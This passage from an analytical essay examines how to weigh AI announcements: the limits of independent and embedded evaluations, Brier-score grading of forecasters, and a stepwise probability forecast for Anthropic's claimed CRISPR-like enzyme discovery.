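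Shared funding can have a similar effect, especially if the funder controls publication. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each using the check described above, and publishes only a favourable report. A false claim has a 39% chance of passing at least one of the three checks (1 − 0.85³), and a true claim is almost certain to. The published pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which raises a 20% probability that the claim is true to 39%, not 60%. This can happen even if all the evaluators are honest. A reader should find out whether the evaluator could have published a failure, and whether anyone else tested the system.

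### What each kind of check can rule out

Nobody appears to have measured how often each kind of check passes false claims, so the order below is a judgement.

| Check | What it can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the developer's code | Invented numbers | Bugs in the code, leaked answers, a weak baseline |
| The same test run by outsiders | A lucky run, undisclosed human help | Answers the system saw in training, errors in the test |
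| New hidden problems | Memorised answers | Heavy practice on the same format |
| A blind contest | Cases or scoring that favour the developer, weak rivals | Poor performance outside the contest |
| A formal proof | Errors in the reasoning | A statement that means something else, or an old result |
| Use by people who pay for failure | A result too unreliable or expensive to be useful | Harm to people other than the buyer |

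Each of the first four checks usually rules out more than the one above it. AlphaFold 2 passed the fourth check, a blind contest, at CASP14.

Of the independent checks, a formal proof in Lean comes closest to certainty, but it only works for claims that people can state mathematically. Paid use tests nearly every step between the laboratory and the customer, but it is slow, and a manager may renew a bad contract to avoid admitting a mistake. It is the strongest evidence when the user loses money if the system fails, as insurers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers have excluded AI-related harms from their policies altogether. The paper attributes this to risks that are new and poorly understood, so the exclusions are evidence of missing data more than of bad products.

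### How scarce second opinions are

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs they found, only one party had reported a result, so most published scores can't be compared with a second party's.

Outsiders seem to have produced most of these single reports, since developers were the only source for about 15% of the pairs on benchmarks for agents and under 1% on safety benchmarks. Many of the 5,816 models are probably too obscure for anyone to test twice. The 98.2% figure therefore means that readers can rarely compare two reports, not that 98.2% of scores are companies' claims about their own products.

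Reports that can be compared often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences are noise. Only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party showed such a gap, perhaps because many pairs lack scores on the same measure.

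Poor documentation makes disagreements hard to resolve. To rerun a test, an outsider needs at least the maximum length of the model's answers and its "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained 0.0% of these basic settings on average, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. The study counted only what reached its databases, so developers may have published some settings elsewhere. But if an outsider has to guess the settings, a lower score could mean that the developer exaggerated or that the guess was wrong, so the likelihood ratio of a failed check moves back towards 1.

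### Outsiders on the developer's terms

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public.

Most outside evaluators have had "black-box" access, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They can send the model questions and read its answers, but cannot examine its internal workings or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. They also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about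 a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

Short deadlines mostly cause testers to miss things. Suppose a thorough evaluation has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability that the model has, a one-week evaluation has a 30% chance, and neither gives false positives. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model lacks the ability should raise that to 83% if the thorough evaluation finds nothing, but only to 59% if the one-week evaluation finds nothing. "Outside experts found no problem" is therefore weak evidence unless the report says how much time and access they had. However, longer evaluations can delay a release, and the developer may change the model before the testers finish.

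Sometimes a company assures outsiders about its results instead of sharing the data. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This had some value, because a false statement would have embarrassed OpenAI if exposed, but METR could not check it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. In early 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and said that the top two were not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

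Independent evaluators have gained better access since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let them work inside the companies with access like an employee's. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. The joint business group appears to break the first condition. A favourable report from METR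 should therefore count for more than one from Accenture, though Accenture's findings may still be right.

OpenAI began its embedded assessment programme with four organisations on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more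 people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

These programmes mainly examine safety, so they won't confirm most of the scores in a launch post. New laws also leave gaps. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits of how large developers handle catastrophic risks. California will officially recognise qualified evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

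### Scoring a forecast

When nobody has checked an announcement yet, a reader may have to rely on the record of whoever made it, or of the critics who dismiss it. The Brier score is a standard way to grade such a record. It takes the probability a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, squares the result, and averages over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. For example:

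- 90% for an event that happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 70% for an event that didn't happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The average is 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time, because the second forecast's error cancelled out the first forecast's advantage.

A good score doesn't always show skill, because some questions are easy, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions. Suppose that five of 100 bold claims come true. A sceptic who gives every claim a 5% chance will score 0.048, which looks excellent, although he can't tell a good claim from a bad one. Another forecaster gives 50% to ten claims, four of which come true, and 1% to the other 90, one of which comes true. She gets a better score, 0.035, and her forecasts are far more useful, because people can use them to decide which claims to take seriously.

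A forecast such as "AI will soon transform medicine" cannot be scored because it has no date, probability or test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same problem in the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell later whether a company kept its commitments. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It judges three of the eight main predictions to be on track and one, that openly available models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four still had no verdict after two years, as two were open and two were too early to grade.

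### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. It is harder to judge whether AI now outperforms them, because Hinton didn't specify which tasks or what test he meant. AI has become good at reading some kinds of scan, as the cancer trial described earlier shows. But Hinton also assumed that a system that reads scans well would replace radiologists, and a medical student who followed his advice would have needlessly given up a good career.

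Developers of driverless cars have missed many of their target dates. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and in 2020 it had none. This is a good reason to discount Musk's dates, but it was a poor reason to conclude that driverless taxis would never work, because Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

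Critics make mistakes too. Those who said in August 2025 that AI progress was stalling were shown to be wrong within a year. Thomas Bloom's record on claims about the Erdős problems is more informative, because he has both exposed a false claim and vouched for a true one.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress.

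| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
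| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters erred in both directions. They were almost exactly right about mathematics and underestimated AI's performance in computer security. They overestimated its performance on SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI's later audit suggests that errors in the test held scores down. Their largest overestimate was of how worried the public would be.

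The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

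AI 2027, the fast-progress scenario published in April 2025, has a mixed record so far. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's creators at AI Futures Project, concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development expected after 12 months would take about 18. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the prediction ($20 billion against $18 billion), but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

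The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and most of those quantities grew roughly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category so that computing doesn't dominate. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on the graph readers saw in 2025. That graph contained an error, and the figure is 104% against a corrected version. The lower figure is fairer for grading what the group published, but the higher one is more relevant to whether its underlying model works.

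The group graded itself, as did the State of AI Report, an annual review. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is good. A forecaster who makes only safe predictions could easily reach 90%. But the report publishes its misses, which most commentators don't do, and this lets outsiders dispute the grades.

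### From one field to another

A good record is most useful for new questions of the same kind. The 2025 forecasters did well on benchmarks and poorly on revenue and public opinion. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were likewise much better on technology than on its social effects. Epoch AI cites a study in which both superforecasters, who have strong general records, and biology specialists drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

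A reader can account for this with the formula for combining close cases with a broader class. Suppose a forecaster has been right on 18 of 20 yes-or-no questions about benchmarks, and the reader gives a starting estimate of 50% the weight of ten cases. For another benchmark question, the estimated chance that the forecaster is right is (18 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 77%. For a question about jobs, the reader might count each past answer as only a tenth of a case, which gives (1.8 + 5)/(2 + 10), or 57%. The size of that discount is a guess, but it would be a mistake to count the benchmark answers in full.

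Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to who is right about the long term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance.

A company's record also needs to be judged separately for each type of claim, as the contrast between AlphaFold 2 and GNoME showed. If a laboratory has reported its test scores accurately for years, there is some reason to trust its next score, but much less reason to trust its forecast of how the model will affect hospitals or jobs.

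## The cases compared, and a forecast for an unsettled claim

The table compares the seven cases as of early December 2026. Two cases have two rows each because they contain announcements that turned out very differently.

| Case | Evidence on the day | First independent check (delay) | Bottleneck | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AlphaFold 2 | Blind contest scored by outsiders | The contest itself (none) | For medicine, evidence that a protein matters in a disease | Transformative within a field |
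| 1. GNoME and A-Lab | Developers' own analysis, peer-reviewed | Chemists' critiques (40 days for A-Lab, four months for GNoME) | Making and testing crystals | No lasting effect |
| 2. ChatGPT | A free product | Public use (same day) | Adoption by firms | Durable improvement |
| 3. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 | Developers' scores, and models anyone could try | Outside tests (days) | Getting people to use reasoning models | Durable improvement |
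| 4. ARC-AGI records | Hidden tasks, scores confirmed by the test's owner | Same day for the scores, four months for the o3 that customers got | Cost per task | Durable improvement for o3, too early for Astra |
| 5. Erdős claim, October 2025 | A post on X without proofs | Thomas Bloom's reply (days) | Knowing what others had already solved | No lasting effect |
| 5. Riemann proof, November 2026 | Files anyone could run | Lean's developers and others (one day) | Experts' understanding of the proof | Too early |
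| 6. Claude Mythos | A few fixed flaws and the developer's own tests | UK AI Security Institute (under three months) | Reviewing and fixing flaws | Durable improvement, provisional |
| 7. AI-written code | Companies' own counts | None of the counts, only trials of the tools | Human review | Transformative within a field, for the tools |

Every announcement that earned "durable improvement" or better gave outsiders something to use, such as a model or a database of predictions, usually within months, while the Erdős claim gave them only a number. GNoME also gave outsiders something to use, a list of crystals, but fell short of that rating because chemists already had enough candidates. Asking whether people were short of what the system produced would have distinguished GNoME from AlphaFold 2. But it would have led forecasters to underrate ChatGPT, which hardly anyone was waiting for, and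 Mythos Preview, whose findings went to maintainers who already had too much work.

Quick independent checks settled claims quickly, but not always in the claim's favor. Bloom refuted the Erdős claim within days, while Mythos Preview earned its provisional grade although few outsiders could test it. Peer review, the size of the advance and the laboratory's name did not separate the successes from the failures either, as AlphaFold 2, GNoME and ChatGPT showed.

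Seven chosen cases can't prove a rule. They contain ten graded announcements and tools, three of which had no lasting effect. Suppose a feature is missing from three of the ten at random. There are 120 ways to choose three items from ten, so the chance that those three are exactly the failures is 1 in 120. Someone who tries twenty such features has about a 15% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. Knowing the outcomes also makes it easier to see which features mattered, so an announcement that nobody can grade yet is a fairer exercise.

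### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares it to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted into the standard gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on X, writing that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

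CRISPR is a bacterium's record of past infections. A bacterium that survives a virus can store a fragment of the virus's DNA in its own, between copies of a short repeated sequence. It then copies the fragments into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and each RNA guides a protein to cut matching DNA if the virus returns. Biologists call this system "programmable" because scientists can choose where the protein cuts by supplying their own guide.

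Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five examples. About 950 agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, drew up about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for closer study. In the key step, described in SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, one agent read the DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes as plain text. It noticed the same short sequence recurring at regular intervals, though the instructions had not mentioned repeats.

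Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has three parts: the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 study of a giant virus called MarsHill had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the neighbouring gene as parts of one system.

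There is some evidence that the array has a purpose. Anthropic's experiments indicate that cells make a set of separate short RNAs from it. In earlier data from other researchers, those RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from one virus's DNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus would gain little from making so much useless RNA.

But nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system edits anything. ART also lacks the genes for the proteins that do the cutting in CRISPR, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic argues for a similar function mainly from resemblance. NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages* reports the company's argument that only a few known systems combine these features, and that several of them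 can perform programmable operations on DNA.

### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022. A 2023 patent filing by ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he advised, includes them and names him as a co-inventor. His group called the systems "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages (unusually large viruses) that carry them, and says it recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

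The group had not published any of this, but Mestre had used Claude throughout. He had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier *published* work on the system, that its biologists cannot see user transcripts, and that Claude was not trained on any. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, but he has stopped using Claude.

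Who knew first and whether Claude learned from Mestre's drafts are separate disputes. Mestre has good support on the first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many in the field already knew about the systems, and reporters saw messages and figures documenting the group's research. Anthropic's reply does not contradict this. Mestre also suspects that Claude learned from his drafts, which Anthropic denies, and outsiders can't check who is right.

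Other biologists mostly found the result interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. Salon's *AI hype promises miracles. That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026) quotes Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology as saying that ART resembles CRISPR in its architecture, but that there is no evidence it does in its function. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*, Bonnie Berger of MIT said that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often and that the bottleneck is working out what they do.

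Amodei was more careful at the United Nations than on X. He told the Security Council that the finding was "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October and still described the function as unknown, and no other laboratory appears to have reported a function since.

### How long CRISPR took

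| Step | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the repeats | 1987 | 2025 or earlier (Copenhagen), 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Experiments show the natural function | 2007 | Not yet |
| Researchers show that it is programmable | June 2012 | Not yet |
| Laboratories edit human cells with it | Early 2013 | Not yet |
| First patient receives the therapy that regulators later approve | February 2019 | Not yet |
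| First approval, in the UK | November 2023 | Not yet |

People who compare ART with CRISPR usually have the CRISPR of 2012 in mind, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct one of its proteins, Cas9, to a DNA sequence of their choice. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy 11 years and 5 months later. ART is closer to the CRISPR of 1987, though biologists now have far better tools for finding out what a gene does. If a laboratory showed at the end of 2028 that ART was programmable, and development then took as long as it did for CRISPR, the first ART therapy would be approved in May 2040.

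### Four dated questions

Scoring the claim of a possible gene-editing mechanism requires turning it into a series of questions that somebody could settle. Each probability below is the author's own judgement, made in early December 2026, and assumes that the previous step has succeeded.

**Is the system real?** This forecast counts the system as real if, by the end of 2027, a group outside Anthropic publishes evidence that the enzyme, its partner and the array belong together. The starting figure of 75% is a guess at how often gene clusters turn out to be real when specialists report them after seeing the same arrangement in several viruses. Nobody seems to have counted. Mestre's work is an independent check. If the system is real, a group that had studied these enzymes for years would probably have found the arrays too (90%). If the pattern is a fluke, the group might still have been misled,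 because it used some of the same data (30%). That likelihood ratio of 3 raises 75% to 90%. The group has already drafted a paper, so the deadline should not lower the figure much.

Whether the system is new depends on what "new" means. The author gives an 85% chance that nobody had published a description of the whole system before 23 September, but only a 5% chance that nobody knew of it. Neither figure belongs in the calculation, because a therapy would work equally well whoever found the enzyme first.

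**Does it have the suggested function?** By the end of 2028, a peer-reviewed paper would have to show that changing the array's RNA changes which DNA sequence the system acts on. The choice of reference class matters most here. MIT News describes a search by Zhang's laboratory that led to new programmable systems, and the Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Doudna and colleagues found unknown relatives of a CRISPR enzyme called Cas13. Both teams had a good idea of the function before they began, because Zhang's started from a feature of Cas9 that binds its RNA guide and Doudna's from a known CRISPR family. Anthropic's agents had no such idea, so judging ART by those successes would make it look too promising.

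A fairer estimate combines Anthropic's few similar systems with a broader class. Suppose three of five similar systems are programmable. Most systems built around reverse transcriptases probably do other things, such as helping bacteria detect viruses or helping viruses compete with rival viruses. The author puts the base rate in this broader class at 5% and counts it as 15 cases, because Anthropic chose the similar systems for their resemblance to ART. The chance that ART is programmable is then (3 + 15 × 0.05) / (5 + 15), or 19%. If it is, there is perhaps a 65% chance that someone will demonstrate it by the end of 2028, so the overall chance of a demonstration by then is about 12%.

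**Will laboratories use it as a tool?** The answer is yes if, by the end of 2029, at least three groups without ties to Anthropic or Copenhagen have published work that uses ART for a purpose other than studying it. Laboratories adopted CRISPR within a year, but it was much easier to use than the editing tools they had. ART would have to do something that CRISPR and its many successors do badly. An enzyme that writes DNA might be good at inserting long new sequences, so the author puts the probability at 30%.

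**Will it be in an approved therapy?** A national regulator would have to approve a treatment that uses ART by the end of 2036. If someone demonstrated ART's function at the end of 2028, that would leave eight years. By 2012, laboratories had three main tools for cutting DNA at a chosen place: zinc-finger nucleases, TALENs and CRISPR. None of them led to an approved therapy within eight years, and only CRISPR had done so by the end of 2023. In the broader class of promising medical findings, 5% led to a licensed treatment in about 20 years. ART would have less time than those findings but would already be a working tool, and these differences roughly cancel out. Counting the 5% base rate as ten cases and adding the three close cases, none of which succeeded, gives an estimate of (0 + 10 × 0.05) / (3 + 10), or about 4%.

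| Question | If the previous step succeeds | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Real, by the end of 2027 | 90% | 90% |
| Programmable, by the end of 2028 | 12% | 11% |
| A laboratory tool, by the end of 2029 | 30% | 3% |
| In an approved therapy, by the end of 2036 | 4% | 0.13% |

So the author's estimate for a therapy by 2036 is about 1 in 770. The figure for laboratory use is a little too low, because ART could be useful without being programmable. Biologists already use other reverse transcriptases routinely, for instance to copy RNA into DNA for analysis. Assuming a 2% chance of such use if the programmable function does not appear raises the laboratory figure from 3% to 5%, but hardly changes the figure for therapy.

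### Halving and doubling the weakest number

The 12% for function has the least support, because nobody has published a test of what the enzyme does.

| Outcome | Function at 6% | Function at 12% | Function at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable, by the end of 2028 | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| A laboratory tool by either route, by the end of 2029 | 3.5% | 5% | 8% |
| In an approved therapy, by the end of 2036 | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.26% |

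Doubling the 12%, 30% and 4% estimates would raise the chance of a therapy by 2036 to only about 1%. An investor could therefore disagree with all three and still conclude that the announcement was a poor reason to sell shares in gene-editing companies. A laboratory that could test the enzyme in a few weeks might reasonably do so, because a 12% chance of a new editing mechanism is high for such a short experiment.

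These observations would change the forecast most:

- **The Copenhagen group's paper.** Four years of work may already have revealed what the system does, so the paper could move the 12% a long way in either direction.
- **A test of whether the enzyme copies the array's RNAs into DNA.** Suppose it would do so 95% of the time if ART is programmable and 50% of the time if it isn't. A positive result would then raise 12% to about 21%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%.
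- **A swap experiment.** If researchers replaced part of the array with a sequence of their own and the system acted on different DNA as a result, the question of function would be nearly settled.
- **Edited human cells from an unconnected laboratory.** This would raise the 30% for laboratory use more than any further result from Anthropic.
- **A trial in patients.** The first CRISPR therapy took four years and nine months from its first patient to approval. At that pace, an ART therapy would have to reach its first patient by about March 2032.

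### What the episode shows about AI and research

ART could turn out to be useless and still show that AI can do part of a biologist's job. It matters little for that question that Mestre was first. If Claude found the pattern without his help, it picked out something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which is better evidence of judgement than finding a pattern nobody else had noticed. If it learned from his drafts, the episode is closer to GPT-5's search for old solutions to Erdős problems. The author puts the chance that Claude did not learn from his drafts at 80%, because Anthropic's denial is specific and a leak would be very damaging to the company. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's training data could search it for passages from the drafts.

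The technical report's six authors all work at Anthropic. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly from the DNA. They also trace this recognition to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports the claim that the model noticed the pattern by reading the sequence, but it doesn't show why an agent looked there.

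The agents did one part of the research. People chose the enzyme family, supplied the examples and ran the experiments. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The biologist's objection to the word "discovery" is fair, but Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, and saving that time is useful even if the harder work remains. Nobody outside the company knows how many other searches it ran before it got a result worth announcing.

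An earlier test is better evidence of what Claude can do in biology, because outsiders measured the results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two models designed small proteins meant to stick to 15 targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) worked, with at least one success for 14 of the targets. All 90 designs for the other target, a bacterial protein, failed. Anthropic gives 10–15% as the typical success rate, though that average comes from other projects with different targets. Adaptyv, which published the data jointly with Anthropic, judged the models' skill to be expert-level. The models had a very long set of instructions, specialised design software and a great deal of computing power.

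Claude is less reliable at some more routine tasks. The computational biologist Laura Luebbert and her team asked several AI agents, including Claude, to retrieve sequences from a standard database of viruses. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool. So an agent that can spot a strange array may still assemble the wrong set of viruses to compare it with.

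A fair test of discovery would be to ask several laboratories for unpublished findings that they have never typed into an AI system. Independent scientists could then run the agents on the raw data behind those findings and count how many the agents recover and how many false leads they report.
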